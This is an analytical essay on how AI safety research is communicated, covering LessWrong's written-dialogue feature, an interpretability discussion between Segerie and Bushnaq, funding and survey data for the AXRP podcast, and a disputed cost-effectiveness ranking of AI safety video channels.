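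The 2021 conversations show that skilled questioners can draw out distinctions, concessions and hidden disagreements, and that other people may still have to turn these into an explanation. They don't show that dialogue explains research badly. The case was unusual because Yudkowsky believed that his central idea was nearly impossible to convey in conversation, and his questioners were opponents with positions of their own. Also, nobody gave similar readers a monologue by him for comparison, and readers who understood the logs without help had less reason to comment.

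Ngo expected further debate with Yudkowsky to keep returning to the same disagreement about how far to trust abstract ideas. He similarly suggested that people instead try to learn to think like Yudkowsky well enough to derive his conclusions themselves, and then look for new ways to explain them.

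## Written dialogues on LessWrong since 2023

The participants in the 2021 MIRI conversations typed on Discord, and MIRI later edited the logs into posts. In October 2023, LessWrong's developers let every user write and publish such conversations on the site itself. The launch post, *Announcing Dialogues*, describes a dialogue as a space for a few invited people to speak with each other. This differs from a post, which is written in one voice, and from a comment section, which anyone can join.

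### How the feature worked

A user gave the dialogue a title and invited other people, who found it among their own drafts. Everyone wrote in a shared document, like Google Docs, and could watch the others type their replies. They could even start answering a message that their partner was still writing, as long as they let the partner post first. The team thought this gave people the benefits of interrupting without cutting anybody off.

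Clark and Brennan pointed out that people who are typing can't easily interrupt at the moment something goes wrong. Seeing a reply in progress restores some of that ability, because a writer may notice a misunderstanding before his partner has finished the paragraph.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, advised people to type at the same time instead of leaving replies for later. In his experience, this made them respond more to each other's confusions. He also suggested publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and continuing if readers were interested. Readers could then comment during the conversation, which a podcast audience can't do. Both people had to agree to publish, and neither could change the other's words without permission.

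### Writing for one person

The team built the feature mainly because explaining something to a particular person feels easier than writing for anyone who might read it. They also hoped readers would get the kind of nuance people usually pick up only by overhearing a conversation.

A few weeks later, the team added a page for finding dialogue partners. *New LessWrong feature*, the post that introduced the page, gives another reason to hold dialogues. Someone may have half-formed thoughts about AI that they could never turn into an orderly talk, and they probably wouldn't prepare one anyway. They might still discuss those thoughts with a friend, and a dialogue leaves a record that others can read.

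Users disagreed about how much effort dialogues saved. One who had taken part in several said that each took much less time than almost any post they had written. Another replied that they took a long time to work out what someone else believed from that person's writing, and just as long to put their own beliefs into words.

All of these reasons concern the writer's effort. In Olah and Carter's formula, a + bN, a dialogue lowers a, the effort of explaining, but may raise b, each reader's effort to understand. Suppose a dialogue saves its writers five hours but takes each of 1,000 readers one minute longer to follow than a well-organised post. The readers lose almost 17 hours in total. But if the writers would otherwise have written nothing, as the team expected would often happen, readers still benefit as long as the dialogue is worth reading.

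On the matching page, users ticked the names of people they wanted to talk to, and could see who had ticked them only if the choice was mutual. To help them choose, the page listed the authors they had upvoted most in the previous 18 months. When two people matched, they received a short form for choosing topics and a preferred format. Many of the suggested topics came from a poll on which disagreements readers wanted to see debated.

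Two users said they would talk to almost anyone who had a topic, but had none themselves, so they didn't want to tick anybody. Another user's top matches all knew far more than the user did, and the user would never message them for fear of distracting them from alignment research. That reluctance matters for explanation because a less knowledgeable partner is more likely to ask what other beginners would want to know.

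### Segerie and Bushnaq on interpretability

*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023) shows how much two well-informed people can get each other to explain. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had recently published a critique of interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks, and Lucius Bushnaq worked on it at the research group Apollo. The text is an edited transcript of a roughly hour-long public discussion, so the speakers didn't have the advantages of the new dialogue editor.

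Segerie doubted that researchers could detect deception by examining a model piece by piece, because there might be no single deceptive piece. Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability research was very bad. He thought researchers went wrong by asking what each neuron does, even though nothing shows that neurons are the basic units of the computation. He expected a network to have a simpler description that a person could write out as a program.

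Segerie summarised this as a proposal to look for some kind of high-level description, perhaps of groups of neurons. Bushnaq said he had in mind a simpler description that would still reproduce the network's detailed behaviour exactly, not a high-level one.

Segerie then gave a concrete example. Researchers had looked for the parts of GPT-2 that decide whether a sentence should continue with "John" or "Mary". Their account of this one small choice was already huge, and it didn't explain all of the model's performance. Segerie asked whether Bushnaq wanted something between that account and totally alien concepts.

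Bushnaq said that wasn't quite right either, and compared the problem to having a record of every transistor in a laptop but knowing nothing about its software. It would be a mistake to ask whether a given transistor belongs to the web browser. You would first need to work out how transistor states correspond to program code. The browser and the operating system would then turn out to be fairly separate, and you could study them one at a time.

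Both of Segerie's guesses were wrong, but each led Bushnaq to state his view more clearly. The laptop analogy is probably the easiest part of the discussion for a newcomer to follow, and Bushnaq hadn't used it in his long opening statement.

Segerie also asked Bushnaq to explain an important term, the dimensionality of the optimum. Bushnaq had argued that networks must contain simple algorithms because they work on data they have never seen, whereas a polynomial with as many parameters as GPT-3 would merely memorise its training text. He used singular learning theory to explain the difference. He first checked that Segerie knew the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that penalises a model for each of its parameters, then said that for neural networks the penalty depends instead on the dimensionality of the optimum.

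Bushnaq explained that if a single setting of the parameters fits the data perfectly, the optimum has dimension zero. If every setting along a line fits perfectly, the dimension is one, and the model is as simple as if it had one parameter fewer. A plane removes two parameters. For a model with d parameters, an optimum of dimension k and n examples, the λ × log n term in the free energy becomes

(d − k) / 2 × log n.

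With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 34.5 if only one parameter setting is perfect and about 27.6 if every setting on a plane is perfect.

Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible. His question led to a definition that most listeners could picture. The definition holds only in simple cases and, like Murfet's rule about squares, gives the wrong coefficient for w⁴.

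Segerie accepted much of the argument but replied that even a short description might be impossible for humans to understand. In the same turn, he asked why reverse engineering should be easier than writing an AI system from scratch, and warned that a readable version of GPT-4 would do more to advance AI than to make it safe. Bushnaq answered the last two points at length but never addressed the first, which was arguably the most serious.

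A commenter later wrote that networks have little reason to become simple unless their developers add a penalty for complexity. A reply, apparently from Bushnaq, explained that the digression into singular learning theory was meant to show why that is false. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that a network reduced from a trillion effective parameters to 100 million would still be far too complicated for people to understand. The commenter clearly knew the subject but had still missed the purpose of an explanation that impressed Segerie.

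Bushnaq asked Segerie very little in return. Segerie thought AI could help people write an understandable system from scratch. Bushnaq objected that neither people nor existing models could do this, and that a model clever enough to manage it would already be dangerous. Segerie replied in his closing remarks that the same worry applies to reverse engineering GPT-4. He also first described his preferred methods there, such as breaking a task into small steps that people can monitor. He concluded that they hadn't converged. Bushnaq had a long response but no time to give it. Readers therefore learn much less about Segerie's alternative than about Bushnaq's hopes for interpretability.

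Asking questions also doesn't help when someone has decided to withhold the answer. When Segerie asked whether Bushnaq's method relied on modularity, Bushnaq said that was one name for it, but that he was being vague on purpose because the details could be hazardous. His explanation therefore leaves out the central step, which is how to find the simpler description.

The discussion also leaves out background that a newcomer would need. It begins in the middle of Segerie's critique, and neither man explains why a model might deceive its developers or defines "grokking", "foom" and "attention heads". Bushnaq checked that Segerie knew the Bayesian information criterion and adjusted his explanation to suit him, but he couldn't check what readers knew.

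### An interview in the same format

One of the first dialogues to use the feature was an interview. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio, what many aspiring researchers get wrong*, the LessWrong user Ruby asks his brother why he left biology to work on AI safety.

Bloom said that in biology, the more likely catastrophes wouldn't cause human extinction and the ones that would were unlikely. Ruby asked him to sketch some of each, which led Bloom to explain his reasoning. He described deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents, and said why arguments about them tend to go in circles. People imagine a malicious attacker to explain how a pathogen could be deadly enough to kill everyone. Adding an attacker makes the scenario less likely, so they turn to accidents, but then they can't explain why an accident would involve such an extreme pathogen.

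Later, Ruby restated Bloom's view that aspiring alignment researchers do too much theory or too much hands-on work, and asked whether more of them needed start-up experience like his. Bloom agreed and added that many people get stuck because they depend on someone else for the reasoning or the engineering.

Ruby kept his questions short and had no theory of his own to defend, so Bloom could finish one thought before starting another. Segerie had to question Bushnaq and argue with him at the same time. But a career decision is much easier to explain than an unfinished theory of neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show that interviewing works better. None of the five finished dialogues that the team listed at the launch seems, from its title, to have mainly explained a research result.

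### What readers made of it

In late 2023, the LessWrong team asked users how they felt about the site. One user had expected dialogues to be cluttered and much too long, with people talking past each other in private language. This sometimes happened, but the user liked dialogues far more than expected because they showed how people arrived at their ideas and where their intuitions came from. Another user found dialogues generally poor to read and thought the good ones were more like interviews, in which someone had something to say and found it easier to tell a curious partner than to write a post. Others called most dialogues mediocre, found the feature confusing, or complained about repeated prompts to start one.

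Commenters who like the dialogues praise them for showing how people think, which is what the team had promised. Few mention coming to understand a particular idea that had been unclear to them, and a dialogue could show how people think while still explaining its subject poorly.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, another dialogue between researchers, had this problem. The participants wanted to find out where they disagreed, and one also hoped to get better at expressing their own views. A member of the site's team featured it with some hesitation, because the most informative points were scattered through the conversation and the reader never got enough depth or concrete detail to think the claims through. The reader mainly learned that researchers may need to explain what a stronger model has that a weaker one lacks, and was left with a question about whether "induction heads",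 supposed mechanisms for continuing repeated patterns, really exist.

Several readers asked for branching threads. In a single thread, when one person makes several points at once, the other has to answer all of them or drop some, as Bushnaq dropped Segerie's best objection. With branches, each point could have its own thread, and readers could skip those they didn't need. Another reader pointed out that people often want to answer two branches with one comment, so the branches would also have to merge.

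Even short messages can rely on things that only the participants know. Habryka and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, used a dialogue to clear up a misunderstanding about moderation that had lasted more than a year. Alfour had thought that LessWrong permitted snide comments about OpenAI because its moderators disliked the company. Habryka explained that he permits a clumsy or aggressive comment if the point would otherwise go unsaid. Alfour summarized this and said his confusion was mostly gone. In the comments, a reader asked who "they" were in one of Alfour's first messages. Habryka had continued the conversation without needing to ask, but another reader had to work out the answer.

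These opinions come from people who chose to comment, and LessWrong's readers are unusual. In a 2023 survey of the community, 38% of those who answered the question had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. More than half worked or studied in computing. If such readers found dialogues hard to follow, newcomers would probably struggle more, but their praise is weak evidence of what newcomers would learn.

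### How much people used it

In that survey, only about 20% of people who answered a question about the site's features knew how to start a dialogue, even though the button was directly below the one for a new post. That figure is less discouraging given that more than 40% of the survey's respondents had never posted or commented.

LessWrong does not seem to have published a count of dialogues for any year. The team had run about ten dialogues by the feature's launch, and the front page then had a section for dialogues with new replies. By March 2024, one user reported that people started a dialogue by visiting another person's profile, and a later comment directed people to a separate page for dialogues. The team had apparently made the feature less prominent, but that doesn't show how many people still used it.

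It is also unclear whether anyone uses it in 2026. In March, LessWrong replaced its editor's software, and *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes the new features without mentioning dialogues. Existing posts and drafts stayed on the old editor, so the published dialogues did not have to change.

The new editor lets a writer invite a language model to read and comment on a draft. The comments could include some of the questions that a writer once needed a partner to ask, although these would depend on what the model predicts readers will find difficult.

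### Dialogues with invented speakers

An author can also write both sides. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* page collects conversations between fictional characters about real subjects. The best-known one on alignment is probably Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which compares aligning an AI system to aiming a rocket at the moon before anyone has worked out the necessary physics. The list also includes an introduction to singular learning theory by Olli Järviniemi. (It mixes in some real dialogues and posts about the feature, so its length is no guide to how popular either kind is.)

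An invented questioner can help the reader by asking for a definition exactly when it is needed, staying on the subject, and raising one objection at a time. He can also hold a beginner's misconception, like the scripted student in Muller's physics videos. The author can rewrite the conversation until every answer leads to the next question, which Segerie and Bushnaq could not do.

But in an invented dialogue, the author also writes the questions, so they can't reveal a misunderstanding he hasn't thought of. If Bushnaq had invented a sceptic, he might not have thought to make the sceptic mistake a simpler description for a high-level one. Yudkowsky had been writing fictional sceptics for years before 2021, and his conversation with Shah still exposed a confusion about corrigibility.

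An author could get some of both advantages by having a real conversation first and then giving the partner's mistakes to an invented character. The dialogue would be much shorter than the conversation, and would include some questions that the author could not have predicted. But it would take more work than an ordinary post or a published chat, so it would lose the main advantage LessWrong's team saw in the format.

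## What audience figures and funders' judgements show

Publishers and funders of AI safety interviews have download counts, watch times, survey ratings and written reasons for several grants. Most of these measure how much attention an interview got or how much people valued it, not how much they understood.

### The grants to AXRP

In April 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects that might affect humanity's long-term prospects, gave Filan $5,280 for audio editing, transcription and recording space. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, explains why in *May 2021* (2021), the fund's report on that round of grants.

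Bergal had listened to or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions. She believed that informal conversations can show better than publications why researchers did their work and how confident they are in their conclusions. Rein's low-confidence guess about how fast time horizons are growing is an example.

She also thought that speech could make research easier to understand, though her evidence was slight. She had found some researchers' talks easier to follow than their papers, and at least one AXRP listener seemed to have had a similar experience. Her example was a talk by Jared Kaplan about his paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as they get larger. A talk has no interviewer, so the example is evidence for the value of informal speech in general, not of Filan's questions in particular.

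Filan reported that AXRP got 200 to 400 downloads an episode. According to a guide that Bergal consulted, this put it in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, but she called that single figure a "pretty dubious" measure of how well a podcast was doing. A download can come from someone who stops after five minutes, and the count leaves out people who only read the transcript. But a few hundred people could be a large share of the researchers interested in a narrow topic.

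Later public figures are incomplete. The podcast app Castbox recorded 1,733 plays over AXRP's first 60 episodes, or about 29 per episode, but it is only one of many apps. According to AXRP's *Supporting the podcast*, the audience is small enough that one listener's feedback can help Filan improve the show.

The fund later gave Filan $23,544 for 12 more episodes. Bergal repeats her earlier reasons almost word for word in the report on that grant, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Filan had sent her survey data comparing AXRP with other resources, but she didn't look at it closely because she already leaned strongly towards funding him. The second grant therefore adds little independent evidence that the podcast works.

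In the same report, Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, addresses more directly whether interviews help people understand research. He had found nobody who could explain Vanessa Kosoy's highly technical alignment research to him in a fairly straightforward way, but had since heard that her AXRP interview was a better introduction than earlier material. Interviews are supposed to make research easier to approach in this way, but Habryka was passing on other people's opinions.

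In June 2023, Habryka also included the $23,544 grant in a list of particularly good ones, to show applicants what a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, wanted to fund. Lightspeed later supported AXRP too. Habryka had abstained from the vote on the 2021 grant, presumably because he knew Filan. The field is small, and the funders, host and guests often know one another, so their favourable opinions may not be independent.

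The second grant comes to $1,962 an episode. In April 2024, Filan received $44,802 for 18 episodes, or $2,489 each. The 2021 grant didn't pay for his time, so a per-episode cost based on it would be much too low. Even the later figures may leave out unpaid preparation, costs that listeners' donations cover, and the guest's time.

### What people said about AXRP

Filan ran a survey in the summer of 2022 that asked people to rate 24 alignment resources. He had other people promote it so that respondents wouldn't rate his podcast more generously because they knew the survey was his. He got usable ratings from 99 people. Since anyone who saw the survey could answer, it has no response rate, and the respondents probably cared more about alignment resources than most newcomers do.

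People rated the usefulness of each resource they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 0 (less than a 20% chance) to 4 (more than 80%).

| Average rating | AXRP | 80,000 Hours podcast | Robert Miles's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to all respondents | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Usefulness to paid alignment researchers | 2.8 | 2.5 or lower | 2.8 |
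| Professionals would recommend it to peers | 3.3 | 2.4 or lower | 2.6 |
| Professionals would recommend it to newcomers | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Newcomers would recommend it to newcomers | 2.4 | 2.6 or lower | 3.4 |

Professionals were more likely to recommend AXRP to each other than anything else on the list except conversations with alignment researchers. They were much less likely to recommend it to newcomers, for whom they preferred the generalist podcast and Miles's explanatory videos. We would expect this from the overhearer argument, because Filan's questions are most useful to people who know roughly what he knows. Professionals gave both ratings, so the gap can't come from comparing two different audiences. Filan found the result a bit disappointing, since he had hoped to help people explore research they hadn't read much about.

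These ratings come from very few people. Filan also published each resource's total usefulness, its average rating multiplied by the number of people who rated it. Among paid researchers, AXRP's total was 22 and its average was 2.8, so about eight of them rated it. About nine people who spent time solving alignment problems, a group that must overlap with the paid researchers, gave it an average of 2.2.

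Newcomers who rated AXRP found it about as useful as respondents did overall, at 2.6. But anyone who got lost and gave up in the first half hour wasn't supposed to rate it, so this figure could leave out many of the listeners for whom the explanation failed.

Respondents rated conversations with researchers at conferences 3.1 for usefulness on average, higher than any podcast. This fits the finding that people understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they overhear it, although respondents may also have found these conversations useful because they can lead to a job or a collaboration.

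None of these ratings shows that anyone understood a result better. A professional could value an interview because it revealed how much a colleague trusts their own paper. People can also find a format clear without understanding the material, as Muller's physics students did.

Other surveys and feedback forms don't seem to have produced published figures on what listeners learned. AXRP (2023) asked listeners three required multiple-choice questions, partly to find out their career stage. 80,000 Hours added a podcast section to its annual user survey, asking which episodes people liked and wanted more of. It also sends a short feedback form after each episode to a podcast advisory group. The group is made up of regular listeners who volunteered, so it probably includes few people who found the interviews hard to follow.

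### What helped people enter the field

People who work in AI safety must understand at least some of it, so surveys of their careers might show which explanations helped them. The largest relevant survey predates AXRP. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future.

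Open Philanthropy invited people by email, usually through someone familiar with them, and many needed more than one sitting to finish the survey. This probably produced more careful answers than an open web form. But the funder and its advisers mostly chose people who were already involved, so someone who listened to interviews, understood none of them and took up another career would not have been invited. Open Philanthropy also published only the ten highest-scoring influences on each measure, partly to avoid making the others look worse than the evidence justified.

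In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents named the organisation as the biggest influence on their careers from effective altruism and related sources, while 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. People who answer its survey are likely to be those it has helped. The figure also combines its podcast with its articles and career advice, and 80,000 Hours can change someone's career plans without explaining a research result to them.

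### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Funders who want to compare channels need a common measure. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed one in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds projects including AI safety videos, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. They start with the time people spend watching and multiply it by three weights:

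quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

The audience weight, Qa, is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for someone with more influence or talent. Abramovitch expected it to usually be between 0.1 and 100.

The fidelity weight, Qf, covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. He set it at 1 for an average video by Robert Miles. If you would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video gets a weight of 1/4.

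The message weight, Qm, ranges from −1 (the opposite of what the rater wants viewers to hear) to 1 (exactly what the rater wants them to hear).

Abramovitch and Chen divided the result by each channel's costs, counting unpaid time at its market value and subtracting any revenue.

Suppose a specialist interview gets 400 views and a general explanatory video gets 100,000.

| | Interview | Explanatory video |
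|---|---|---|
| Views | 400 | 100,000 |
| Length in minutes | 120 | 20 |
| Share watched | 30% | 30% |
| Viewer-minutes | 14,400 | 600,000 |
| Cost | $2,400 | $20,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 6 | 30 |
| Audience weight | 10 | 2 |
| Fidelity weight × message weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 30 | 30 |

The video gets five times as much attention per dollar, but the two tie because the interview's expert viewers count for five times as much. If the experts' weight were 50, the interview would score 150 to the video's 30, and if it were 5, the interview would score only 15. All three weights are within Abramovitch's usual range, so two people who agree on the viewing figures and costs can still rank the channels in opposite orders.

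Abramovitch had only a loose basis for his own audience weights. He asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, mostly at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, and at a regular social event. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a weight of 4. He also suggested income as a rough guide to weighting viewers, so that the average American would count about seven times as much as the average person.

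Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, rather than from long podcasts or very short clips.

The Cognitive Revolution was the exception among interview podcasts, ranking near the top largely because of its sponsors. Two years of the show cost an estimated $750,000 and brought in an estimated $500,000. Subtracting the revenue leaves a third of the cost, which triples the show's score. Sponsorship shows that advertisers value the audience, but it doesn't make the interviews clearer.

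### The dispute over the ranking

Several of the creators challenged their figures on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts The Inside View and posts short clips on TikTok, said that his TikTok viewing time had been underestimated by about a factor of ten. He also thought his costs were only $8,000, because he had worked for four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that he had counted everyone's unpaid time, and that 13 weeks of work came to $26,000. Trazzi accepted that figure but still calculated 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the ranking.

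Trazzi's other corrections affect interviews more directly. When a channel hadn't supplied its own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each video. For Trazzi's most popular podcasts, viewers watched an average of only 12%. At that rate, the interview in the example would fall from 30 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 12.

He also objected to the weights for his YouTube channel, which multiplied to 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's 12. One of his most popular videos was an interview with Miles himself. Trazzi's own estimate was

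6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7,

which would raise the channel's score by a factor of 13.5 without a single extra view. Abramovitch defended his weights but encouraged people to enter their own. Chen didn't expect people to agree about quality, and wanted them to be able to write down their estimates and compare them.

Miles also suggested corrections to the ranking. He thought it overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, which together made him look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than he was.

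Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first, which would count against long interviews. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a video shorter than a minute, and that the value of watching falls only slightly with length. Neither had data. The value of extra minutes probably depends on the aim, since a viewer can learn in one minute that a result exists but needs longer to follow the argument for it.

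Dickens also ranked the ten channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while The Cognitive Revolution had 23 and The Inside View had 7. The Future of Life Institute's podcast was joint third with 35. But Trazzi had pointed out that the 17 million views counted for it were for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast itself had about a million. If the estimated cost of $500,000 covers only the podcast, it got 2 views per dollar and falls to ninth place.

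Trazzi argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that viewing time is the wrong measure if funders want people to act. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group got 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. Trazzi proposes multiplying a video's views by the share of viewers who take the action it promotes.

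He admitted that this could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. It also wouldn't measure how well a video or interview explains the research, since a viewer can send an email after 17 seconds without understanding why alignment is difficult, and a researcher who learns to understand a theorem from an interview may not take any action that can be counted.

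Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video, and that a more accurate title would have asked about the cost per view. He prefers videos that stop to ask questions, and acknowledged that he isn't impartial. At the start of one of his workshops, about 10% of participants compare the importance of AI to the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% do. But this measures a change of opinion, which a persuasive video could produce without explaining anything. Asking participants why a particular safety method might fail would test their understanding better.

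80,000 Hours also says it lacks good data on who is watching its videos or whether they change what viewers do. Its first big video on AI took about 450 staff hours and cost about $160,000. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, which works out at about 11 cents per hour watched. It estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website.

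With that range, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs between $0.33 and $33. An AXRP episode of median length that cost $2,489 and had 400 listeners, all of whom finished it, would cost about $3.50 an hour. This is more than 30 times the price of an hour of the video, but if an hour of AXRP is worth an hour of reading, it could be either ten times worse value or nine times better. (The 400 downloads date from 2021, so the true cost may well be lower.)

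Mox cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its pitch for a three-month fellowship that would pay 20 people to make AI safety videos and podcasts. The figure is a reasonable argument that the fellowship would be a cheap way to get attention, but a fellow could reach it whether they explained the research well or badly.

### What an interview costs the researcher

A typical AXRP episode lasts less than two hours, so a guest might spend only about five hours on it, including preparation and a longer recording session. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, gave a rough price for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's work. He would be very excited to buy it for $50, would weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. At $100 an hour, the guest's five hours are worth $500, or a fifth of the 2024 grant for an episode,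 though a senior researcher's time would be worth more.

Writing usually takes much longer. Wentworth spent about two months trying to explain one result, which is more than 80 hours even at ten hours a week. 80,000 Hours spends three or four weeks on the outline and script of each video, and calls scriptwriting its biggest bottleneck. In the round that first funded AXRP, the Long-Term Future Fund paid $2,491 for a paper or blog post applying ideas about cognition and evolution to alignment. An AXRP episode received almost exactly the same amount in 2024, although the written work involved research as well as explanation.

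An interview saves the researcher time partly because other people do more of the work. Filan reads the papers and prepares questions, and others help him edit and transcribe the recording. But it saves time only if the researcher would otherwise have written an accessible explanation, which many never do. Rein and Murfet had already written papers when Filan interviewed them, so the podcast was an extra task for them.

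A written explanation can also serve every later reader, while a researcher in demand may explain the same work to several hosts, as Murfet did, and has to repeat the effort each time.

### Who gets the credit

Gleave thought that universities and large AI companies gave people too little incentive to distil research, and that the need for distillation would grow with the field. An interview partly avoids this problem for researchers who discuss their own ideas. It takes them a few hours, and the episode title usually includes their name, so listeners know whose ideas they are. The host gets an audience and sometimes a grant, but the work probably counts for little in an academic career.

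Trazzi compares researchers with new ideas to people hunting for gold, and podcasters to messengers who spread the news of where it is. He wanted to give original videos more weight, because someone who has already seen four videos about an idea gains less from a fifth. That seems fair to a podcast that repeats a well-known argument. But when Filan asked about differential equations, Rein explained why METR leaves expertise out of its measure, and his reason wasn't in the paper. Someone would have to compare the interview closely with the paper to notice this and credit the podcast for it.

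Viewing figures make it even harder to say who contributed what. The Cognitive Revolution once republished Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans. Viewing time for that copy counted towards The Cognitive Revolution's total, although Trazzi had asked the questions and Evans had done the research.
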